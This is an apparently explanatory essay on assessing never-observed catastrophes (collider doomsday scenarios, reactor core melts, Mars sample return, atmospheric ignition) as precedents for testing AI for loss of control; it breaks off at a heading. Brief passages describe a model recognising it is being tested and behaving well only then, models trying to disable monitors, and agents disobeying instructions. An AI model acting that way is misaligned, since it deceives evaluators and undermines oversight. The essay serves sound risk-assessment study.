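# How physics, nuclear power and planetary protection assess catastrophes that have never happened, and what this shows about testing AI for loss of control

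## The problem of assessing a catastrophe that has never happened

Most risk assessment starts from a count of past events. Insurers know how many houses burn each year and airlines know how often engines fail, so both can estimate future losses from past ones. Some hazards have little or no such record. Physicists had to judge whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth before anyone had run it. Engineers had to estimate how often the core of a power reactor would melt while the industry was still young. Space agencies that want to bring rocks back from Mars have to judge whether anything in them could harm life on Earth, though no mission has yet returned any.

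Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of decision. Some researchers think that advanced AI systems could act outside human control, but this has never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate how likely it is. The older fields developed ways to assess a danger without a history of accidents. Whether each method also works for AI depends on what it uses in place of that history.

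### Terms

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "hazard" to mean the source of a risk and "harm" to mean the adverse outcome that may result. It also cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk, which has three parts: a scenario of what can happen, its likelihood, and its consequences. In a reactor, the hazard is the radioactive fuel. One scenario is a broken cooling pipe followed by a failed pump, and the consequence is a release of radioactivity.

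Likelihood can be expressed as a probability or a frequency, and the two are easy to confuse. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that applies to a single trial or a stated period, such as one flight or one mission. A frequency is an expected number of events per unit of time or use, such as failures per hour. The difference matters because even a tiny frequency can produce a substantial probability of failure across a large fleet. Civil aviation commonly requires a critical system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

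A track record shows how often an event has happened. If the event has never happened, the record can only set an upper limit on its probability, and the actual probability may be far lower.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Suppose that a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of disaster, and sees no disaster. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

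(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, trace it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and illustrate it with a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. If 100 patients are moved and none is harmed, the risk of harm could still be as high as 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues made the same point to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some had claimed zero deaths in their own series of operations as keyhole surgery spread.

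The rule also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a claim about risk. Showing that a risk is below one in a million per trial takes about three million trials without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 4.6 million at 99%. No one may run these trials if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. For the hospital, Quigley and colleagues' formula for a best estimate, 2/(5n), gives 0.4%, less than a seventh of the upper bound. Multiplying several upper bounds together compounds the pessimism at each step. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for being candid rather than conservative, by putting all the available information into the starting belief and then reporting the full range of uncertainty.

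Littlewood and Strigini show how heavily an assessment of software reliability depends on the observer's starting belief. They imagine an observer who begins in complete ignorance of a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so the program has only even odds of lasting as long again. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. They apply similar reasoning to a developer's past successes. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who began in ignorance should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which after ten successes still leaves one chance in twelve of failure. An observer can reach a much stronger conclusion from a short test only by starting with a strong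 belief, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a belief must have a scientific foundation.

Testing more copies of a system at once can still leave the wait for a very rare failure impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The paper gives an exception in which a system receives one input a month in use but can be tested with ten a second, which shortens the wait to 16 days. Faster testing therefore helps when test inputs are easy to produce and resemble real use.

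AI models can be tested quickly and cheaply, so the rule of three is useful for them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to evaluations in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a harm occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. Clean results are much weaker evidence about rarer harms. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, multiplies the odds that the harm rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by only 0.77. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds that a model has the higher of two harm rates, one twice the other, if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones would help more than longer tests. If a procedure succeeds nine times in ten against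 a dangerous model and one time in ten against a safe one, a single clean attempt provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark. Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations and has not measured any procedure that achieves them.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. That assumption can fail for an AI model because the model, unlike a pump, may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). It may then behave well in every trial for that same reason, in which case a hundred thousand clean results provide little more information than a few.

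The rule of three also requires the tester to know which event to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its method bounds the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen, and the bound stays valid however often the tester checks it before deciding to stop testing. The method still needs sessions drawn from the tasks that users will set, or a known correction for the difference. It also counts a new kind of trivial error the same as a new kind of disaster.

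### The feared events and the people who had to decide

In physics, the feared event was the destruction of at least the Earth. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three scenarios: a black hole that draws in ordinary matter, a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of quark matter that might convert normal matter into more of itself. Similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider led the management of CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, to request a safety report, which appeared in 2003. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), updated it as the machine neared completion. Direct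 testing was impractical. If one trial is RHIC's planned life of ten years, the rule of three requires three million trials without a disaster, or 30 million years of running, to put the risk below one in a million. The laboratories still had to decide whether to switch the colliders on, and Jaffe and colleagues explicitly declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

In nuclear power, the feared event was a core melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a loss of cooling can melt it and release radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors in the United States, published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, diagrams that trace how the failures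 of parts combine into an accident. Core damage has since occurred at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so nuclear power is the only one of the three fields where one can check the forecasts against actual accidents.

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping life from one world from contaminating another. For missions returning to Earth, the feared event is back contamination, the release of harmful extraterrestrial organisms or active molecules into the Earth's biosphere. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. The risk first became a practical question with the Apollo programme, when NASA quarantined the astronauts who returned from the Moon in 1969. The decision about Mars samples has yet to be made, and it falls to the space agencies that plan to return them and to their governments.

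AI loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. If an agent disobeys an instruction and its operator then shuts it down, that is not loss of control, because the operator regained control. The AI incidents of 2026 were not loss of control either. Developers decide whether to train and release a system, and under current rules they are increasingly expected to justify that decision. Jackson and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit, all of which call for assessments of large-scale risk but largely leave the method open.

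### Is loss of control too speculative to test for?

A sceptic can argue that tests for loss of control are uninformative. A laboratory result, such as whether a model tries to disable its monitor, matters only if it predicts what will happen in the world. Kaur borrows a standard from medicine, under which a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Without a single case of loss of control, nobody can check whether a test predicts it.

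Theory does not obviously fill the gap. Jackson and colleagues observe that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings where nobody can list the failures in advance. Developers also fit AI models to data instead of designing them part by part, so they have no complete description of a model's internal logic. The assessor therefore has only a starting belief and tests too weak to change it much. On this view, a published probability of loss of control is one person's opinion expressed as a number, and a passed test may do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have stayed careful.

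The older fields usually had no record of catastrophe when they began, and they did not treat this as a reason to avoid assessing the risk. If Brookhaven had insisted on a record before assessing the danger of strangelets, it would have had to wait for the disaster. A developer who releases an AI system without judging its risk is still acting as if the risk were low enough. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that when a risk threatens a great many lives, examining it in detail is a moral duty as well as a rational one. They note that governments spend large sums on assessing asteroid impacts, although experts put the annual probability of a large one at about one in a billion.

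Calling AI risk "speculative" also doesn't distinguish it from the risks other fields have assessed. Nobody has ever seen a strangelet, but physicists could name four conditions that would all have to hold for one to be dangerous, then look for evidence on each. AI systems, by contrast, already exist, and researchers can run them as often as their budgets allow. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all of them combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the remaining risks. They want the same for AI, but concede that the opacity of current models is an obstacle to such guarantees.

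The disagreement turns on what stood in for the record. Physicists had well-tested laws, and even so Jaffe and colleagues warned that no limit is possible for someone who "allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Reactor engineers had failure data for pumps and valves. If AI has nothing comparable, the precedents are of little help to it; if it has even a weaker equivalent, the sceptic has shown only that the assessment will be rough. The older fields drew on five substitutes:

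- Natural experiments, where nature has already produced the conditions in question, as cosmic rays have done for high-energy collisions.
- Physical limits, where a calculation from known laws shows that the feared process cannot sustain itself.
- Decomposition into parts, where engineers split a rare accident into commoner failures, measure those and combine the results.
- Containment, where engineers who cannot tell whether a danger is real build barriers against it and work out how likely the barriers are to fail.
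- Tests for an unknown agent, where biologists search a sample for signs of life or of harm without knowing which organism they are looking for.

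## Bounding a danger with natural experiments

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier atomic nuclei that arrive from space at close to the speed of light. They have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, and the most energetic of them collide more violently than anything in a collider. Physicists who had to judge the safety of a new machine therefore asked whether the feared disaster would already have happened. Their argument has three steps:

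1. The process has already occurred in nature, and physicists can estimate how often.
2. It occurred under conditions at least as severe as those in the planned experiment.
3. If it had caused the feared harm, the damage would be visible today.

If all three hold, the number of harmless natural events bounds the risk from the artificial ones. The first step is mostly arithmetic, and nearly all the problems have been with the other two.

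### Counting collisions

Ellis and colleagues made the count for the LHC in their 2008 safety review. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts (eV) or more hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and an age of 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Multiplying the three gives the number of impacts so far:

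5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

At its design rate, the LHC produces about a billion proton collisions a second in each of its two main detectors, for about ten million seconds a year. That should give about 10¹⁷ collisions in each detector over the planned life of the experiments. On these figures, cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has been through about a billion. Ellis and colleagues estimate a total of 10³¹ for all the stars in the visible universe.

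The rule of three converts these counts into upper bounds on risk. A hundred thousand programmes without a disaster put the risk from one more below about 3 in 100,000, which offers little reassurance when the planet is at stake. The Sun's billion programmes lower the bound to about 3 in a billion.

The threshold of 10¹⁷ eV needs explaining, because the LHC's own collisions have an energy of only 14 TeV, or 1.4 × 10¹³ eV. In the LHC two protons of 7 TeV each meet head on. Their momenta cancel, so all 14 TeV can go into making new particles. A cosmic ray usually strikes a particle that is standing still. The momentum it brought has to go somewhere, so most of its energy stays in the forward motion of the debris. For a proton of energy E that hits a proton at rest, the energy left over for new particles is about √(2Emc²), where mc² is the energy equivalent of the proton's mass, about 0.94 GeV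 (a GeV is a thousandth of a TeV). Setting this equal to the LHC's 14 TeV, or 14,000 GeV, gives

E = 14,000² / (2 × 0.94) ≈ 10⁸ GeV = 10¹⁷ eV.

A cosmic ray needs about 7,000 times the LHC's collision energy to produce an equivalent collision. Some have far more, with the highest recorded energies around 10²⁰ eV, equivalent to well over 100 TeV in a collider.

### Fast debris and slow debris

The same calculation shows the weak point of the argument. The debris of a cosmic-ray collision keeps the incoming momentum, so a heavy new particle made at the LHC threshold would leave the collision within about one part in 100 million of the speed of light. It could pass straight through the Earth, while the same particle made in a collider could be almost at rest and might stay. The Earth's survival would then not be evidence that the collider is safe, because the second step of the argument fails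 when the particles' speeds differ this much.

For the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state (vacuum decay), speed makes no difference, because a bubble of the new vacuum would spread at the speed of light wherever it started. Hut and Rees worked out this case in 1983, and Jaffe and colleagues updated it for RHIC. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now. RHIC was to make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, and dividing that number by the number of natural collisions bounds the risk from RHIC at 2 × 10⁻³⁶. If only nuclei as heavy as gold could trigger the decay, the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, because such nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays and each collision needs two of them.

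Magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, are also an easy case. Matter slows them so strongly that the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made.

Black holes were harder to rule out. For RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues did not need cosmic-ray evidence. Using pessimistic assumptions throughout, they calculated that gravity in a collision would have only 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form a black hole. But by the time of the LHC, some theorists had proposed that space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and that gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. In some versions of this proposal, the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such a hole to evaporate in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds through the process that Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s, but nobody has observed that process directly.

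Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, supposed for the sake of argument that the holes last forever, contrary to the prediction, and asked what would stop one. A hole with an electric charge loses energy to the matter it crosses, as any charged particle does, and physicists have measured that loss for other particles. The Earth would stop charged holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, half the largest mass the LHC could in principle produce, and the Sun would stop them well beyond 100 TeV. The survival of both bodies therefore rules out a danger from charged holes.

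A black hole without charge interacts only through gravity. It would hit something about once while crossing the Earth, and neither the Earth nor the Sun would stop it. Giddings and Mangano thought it very odd for a black hole to lose its charge without evaporating, since charge loss and evaporation follow from similar quantum principles. They could not strictly exclude it, so they looked for something denser than the Sun.

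White dwarfs and neutron stars are the remains of burnt-out stars. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth, and a neutron star packs it into a ball about 10 kilometres in radius. White dwarfs can stop neutral black holes of the kind the LHC might make. If such black holes grew quickly, the white dwarfs that cosmic rays have bombarded for a billion years or more would have disappeared.

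Giddings and Mangano then examined how fast a hole would grow. The speed depends on the crossover distance, where gravity changes from its strong short-range form to its ordinary one. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an atom is roughly one ångström in radius), a hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 15 ångströms, holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so there is no crossover distance at which the LHC's holes would be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, which makes the overlap more convincing.

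Neutron stars are denser than white dwarfs, but their strong magnetic fields drain energy from fast charged particles, so the most energetic cosmic rays never reach the surface with their full energy. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit a companion star. Cosmic rays strike the companion, and any neutral black hole they make there can travel on into the neutron star, because the magnetic field does not affect it. Ordinary white dwarfs have fields too weak to undermine the main argument.

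This repair makes the argument depend on a model of how black holes slow down and absorb matter, whereas the simple version of the cosmic-ray argument needs no theory of how the harm would come about. The model is fairly reliable, because a black hole can grow large only by drawing in matter from distances much greater than its own size, and the physics at those distances is well tested.

### Strangelets, the Moon and collisions in space

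The fear of strangelets began in July 1999, when the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned them in *Scientific American* while answering a letter about black holes at Brookhaven. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, notes the irony that he was trying to reassure readers. Wilczek later wrote the RHIC review with three others.

That review set out four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk. Very small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, since a collision could make only small ones. A collision of heavy nuclei would have to be able to produce such a lump. Finally, the lump would need a negative charge, because a positive one would gather electrons and sit in the surrounding material like an unusual atom. A negative strangelet would pull in the positive nuclei of ordinary matter and absorb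 them one after another, in the worst case until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely and then looked for natural evidence. They could not use the Earth, because its atmosphere consists of light elements and making a strangelet, if it is possible at all, should require a collision between heavy nuclei. They used the Moon instead, which has no atmosphere and has iron in its rocks. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface with at least the energy of Brookhaven's earlier and weaker accelerator, the AGS.

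The speed problem returns here, because fast strangelets would break up in the lunar soil before they came to rest. Jaffe and colleagues modelled this and took a pessimistic result, in which a strangelet made on the Moon is a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. The 10²⁸ collisions then count as only 10²². Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ over the life of the machine. The answer changes enormously with the kind of collision that one accepts as equivalent to RHIC's:

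| Colliding nuclei | Minimum energy | Collisions on the Moon | Bound on a disaster over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron | AGS | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron | AGS | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no bound) |

Jaffe and colleagues favoured the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and regarded iron as heavy enough. But the last row most resembles RHIC, and it gives no protection. Kent (2000) stressed this in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Writing as a self-appointed devil's advocate, he argued that the lunar bound fails, without any exotic physics, if gold makes strangelets and iron does not.

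Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had already rejected the Moon as a natural experiment for a different reason. If strangelets always form at rest relative to the centre of the collision, every one made at RHIC would be slow enough to survive, while every one made on the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would break up. They instead used the rare cases where two cosmic rays of similar energy meet almost head on in empty space, because the debris of such a collision is slow, as it is in a collider.

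Their bound uses p, the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Over ten billion years, head-on collisions between heavy cosmic rays would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun condenses from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas, so it would form with about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets inside it. A single strangelet would consume the star in an explosion at least as bright as a supernova. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars, so it would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of these explosions a year.

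Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues estimated that an unknown type could not raise that rate by more than half without being noticed, which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was to make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the bound on the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Dar and colleagues described RHIC as safe to run for 500 million years. That wording is loose, because the bound allows up to a one in 500 million chance of disaster every year, including the first.

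They also considered strangelets that consume a star slowly, without an explosion. Galaxies full of such stars would be brighter than the galaxies we observe, which gives the same limit. The limit is a hundred times weaker under their most pessimistic assumption about how quickly strangelets consume a star.

The supernova argument also has gaps. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. One made at RHIC would then have time to come to rest in the surrounding material and start growing, while one made in space would decay long before it reached a star. Kent added that contact with hydrogen, which is most of what a strangelet would meet in space, might turn it into something harmless, or that the recoil from absorbing hydrogen nuclei might speed it up until a later collision broke it apart.

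Kent thought the weakest assumption was the speed below which a strangelet survives a collision. Dar and colleagues put it at a tenth of the speed of light, by analogy with ordinary nuclei. The bound varies with the cube of this speed, so if the true speed were ten times lower, the bound would be a thousand times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

The lunar and supernova arguments each cover some of the cases that the other misses. The lunar bound still applies to short-lived strangelets, because one made on the Moon has as much time to react as one made at RHIC, and the supernova bound still applies to strangelets produced at low speed. To escape both bounds, strangelets would have to combine two unlikely properties, for instance by forming only at rest and decaying at just the wrong rate. Jaffe and colleagues called the first assumption bizarre and the second highly contrived. They still conceded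 that, on worst-case assumptions, observation alone cannot provide a satisfactory limit.

They did not think this mattered much. A loophole in a bound removes one reason for confidence without making the disaster more likely. Their main reason for confidence was that a strangelet would have to form from the debris of the collision, and AGS data showed that each extra proton or neutron in a clump cuts the yield by a factor of about 50. This put the probability of RHIC producing a typical dangerous strangelet during its life at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, some 24 orders of magnitude below the best lunar bound. That estimate is only as reliable as the model behind it, which is presumably why they looked for natural evidence.

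Data from RHIC later supplied some of the missing support. By 2008 the collider had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in weight, and Ellis and colleagues reported that the same model described the particles from copper and from gold. That makes it harder to argue that gold is special. The particles' measured speeds also varied at least as much as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. In the model, each collision reaches about 1.6 trillion degrees, hot enough to melt almost any strangelet as it formed. This evidence is good, but it came after the decision to switch the machine on.

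### Only survivors can look back

The third step, that the damage would be visible, seems the safest of the three, but it is a problem when the evidence is the Earth's own survival. If the Earth had turned into strange matter, we would not have been there to notice. Anyone who checks whether their own planet has survived will find that it has, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, call this an observation selection effect. Their example is a universe in which vacuum decay sterilises a typical neighbourhood every 10,000 years. A few places would escape for billions of years by luck, and all the observers would live in them.

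The count of 3.5 × 10²² impacts on the Earth is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and so is the count for the Sun, because we could not have survived the destruction of either. Better evidence comes from objects whose destruction would have left us unharmed. Tegmark and Bostrom point to the other planets of the solar system, to planets seen crossing in front of other stars, and to stars more than ten billion years old. White dwarfs and distant supernovae also meet this condition, so the calculations by Giddings and Mangano and by Dar and colleagues, which were meant to solve the problem of speed, largely solve this one too. The Moon is a less clear case, because life on Earth might also have been destroyed if the Moon had turned into strange matter.

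This remedy does not work for vacuum decay. The bubble would travel at the speed of light, so no one could see it destroy a distant region before it reached them. The count of 10⁴⁷ harmless collisions, which gave by far the strongest bound, is therefore also the most exposed to observer selection.

Tegmark and Bostrom bounded the rate of sterilising catastrophes indirectly, using the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that such events strike any region at random, on average once in a time τ. The chance that a region has escaped them until time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, the few surviving observers should mostly be on planets that formed early, because regions rarely survive long enough for later planets to produce observers. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. They combined this date with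 an estimate of when habitable planets form to rule out a τ shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and shorter than 1.1 billion years at 99.9%. They rounded the second result to a natural catastrophe rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per year.

They then used the RHIC review to extend this bound to colliders. They read the review as showing that nature would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would, so they divided the natural bound by a thousand to get a bound of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators.

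Adrian Kent objected to both halves of this argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a reply to its first version. Most of the catastrophes in question can only strike a planet that already exists. If they come at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer the rate from its formation date. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for scenarios that the evidence from other planets and stars doesn't cover. Inferring the risk from the formation date does work for vacuum decay, because a bubble would destroy a region whether or not a planet had formed there yet.

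Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. He wrote that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC review supports a factor of only ten, which would make the bound 10⁻¹⁰. This makes little difference for vacuum decay, because natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by more than 10²⁵ to one even if only gold counts. It does matter for strangelets, where the whole dispute is about which natural collisions are comparable to RHIC's. The bound of 10⁻¹² is best treated as conditional on the second step, and it could fail for reasons other than the selection effect.

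### Larger machines

The cosmic-ray argument weakens as collider energy rises, because cosmic rays quickly become rarer at higher energies. Dar and colleagues noted this problem for the LHC, which also collides heavy nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. On the same worst-case assumptions, the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000. Applying that factor to their RHIC figure would give an upper bound on the risk of about one in 10,000 per year. They advised finding a better argument before the LHC ran, and suggested that accepting iron as a substitute for lead in the argument would increase the safety margin by some 11 orders of magnitude. The 2008 review relied instead on the furnace model, which predicts fewer strangelets at the LHC than at RHIC.

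Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, took up the question for a machine with seven times the LHC's energy. They dealt only with black holes and assumed, as Giddings and Mangano had, that the holes never evaporate. In theories with more than six dimensions of space and time, a hole in the Earth would need longer than the lifetime of the solar system to grow. With six it might need only 100,000 to a million years, so that was the case they had to exclude. (Five dimensions could give similar times, but only with very fine tuning.)

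White dwarfs are still sufficient evidence against a danger from charged black holes. Any such hole that the collider could make would also have formed on white dwarfs, stopped inside them and destroyed them within about 40,000 years. This conclusion requires only that protons make up more than 1.5 in 100,000 of the cosmic rays at the relevant energies, and measurements show that they do.

Neutral holes are only partly ruled out, because the heavier ones would come from cosmic rays so energetic that even a white dwarf could not stop the resulting holes. Sokolov and Pshirkov could exclude neutral holes only if the energy at which gravity becomes strong (the Planck mass of the theory) is below 7.3 TeV, but the collider could make holes for values up to nearly 14 TeV. Knowing the exact make-up of cosmic rays would raise the limit to 7.4 TeV at best.

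A neutron star would stop practically any hole, so astronomers might close the gap by finding old neutron stars in the dense gas near the centre of our galaxy. Detecting neutrinos of much higher energy than any seen so far might also close it, because magnetic fields do not deflect neutrinos. Until then, the assurance within the gap comes from theory. Sokolov and Pshirkov note that a growing hole should at some point begin to evaporate faster than it can absorb matter, even on the accounts that question whether the smallest holes evaporate.

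### Meteorites from Mars

For as long as Mars and the Earth have existed, large impacts have thrown pieces of the Martian crust into space, and some have landed on the Earth. *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions*, a 2009 report by the US National Research Council, considers what this natural transfer implies for a spacecraft that would bring back rocks deliberately.

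The case for relying on Martian meteorites as evidence follows the same three steps. Martian rock has arrived routinely for billions of years, some of it essentially unaltered. Nobody contained it, sterilised it or chose where it landed, and life on Earth has continued. A sample-return mission would add a small, sealed quantity. If Mars had an organism that could do great harm here, it would already have had many opportunities to do so.

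The Council did not accept this as a reason to relax, first because nobody knows whether a Martian microbe could survive being blasted off the planet, crossing space and hitting the Earth. The shock of ejection might heat the rock enough to sterilise it, or radiation might kill whatever was inside during the crossing. A spacecraft would spare its cargo most of this. The simple cosmic-ray argument has much the same flaw, since nature may deliver the dangerous thing in a harmless state, while the artificial version delivers it intact. A mission can also choose what to collect, including ice or salt deposits. The Council notes that microbes on Earth can stay viable in both for very long periods, and such material seems less likely than solid rock to survive an impact that throws it off a planet.

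The second objection is that the harm might not be visible. An exploding star is hard to overlook, but if a Martian organism had caused an epidemic or a die-off in the distant past, nothing obvious would distinguish it from the many others in the Earth's history. The Council concluded that present evidence is not enough to assess what such arrivals have done or might yet do. Selection adds to the problem, because we could only be here if no arrival had wiped out our ancestors. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues more generally that this effect erases or heavily skews the evidence of past catastrophes in the Earth's record.

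Physicists could repair their argument by finding stars that were dense enough and far enough away. The meteorite argument has no obvious similar repair, because the Earth is the only inhabited planet we can examine. Research could still strengthen the second step, and the Council recommended studying whether living organisms can travel between the planets in meteorites. The long record of harmless arrivals is evidence about living samples only if they can. The Council judged the risk of large-scale harm to be low but "not demonstrably zero", and advised keeping everything from Mars in containment until it has been sterilised or tests show it to be safe.

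## Calculating whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who first worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere knew of nothing in nature that heats the Earth's air as much as a bomb does, so they had no natural experiment to rely on and had to calculate the answer. A fire spreads only if each burning region ignites the next before it cools. If physicists can show from known laws that heat must escape faster than the reaction can supply it, the fire will go out, whatever lit it. This safety argument rests on a physical limit, so it needs no record of past events, but it holds only if the laws are right and the calculation includes every process that matters.

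### The question in 1942

Atomic nuclei all carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed, as in a very hot gas. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might produce enough heat to fuse the hydrogen in air and water into helium. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), the fear was that the energy released would cause further fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned.

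J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the physicist who had hired him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided to continue with the bomb, because Germany might be building one, and to calculate the risk of ignition at the same time. The film *Oppenheimer* sends him to Albert Einstein instead, and Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* reports that the film's director wanted more impact on the audience.

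It is hard to say how complete the answer was by July 1945, when the Trinity test set off the first bomb. Teller and Emil Konopinski apparently wrote a report in 1943, but it was never published. People now cite the calculation in "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. That report is from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, although Hackaday dates it to six months before.

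Most of the physicists at Trinity seem to have thought the question was settled. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said in an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that it never occurred to him that the bomb would ignite the air. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was less sure. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for a moment that the air had ignited.

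Three months later Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had required extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier risk look larger.

### Energy gained and energy lost

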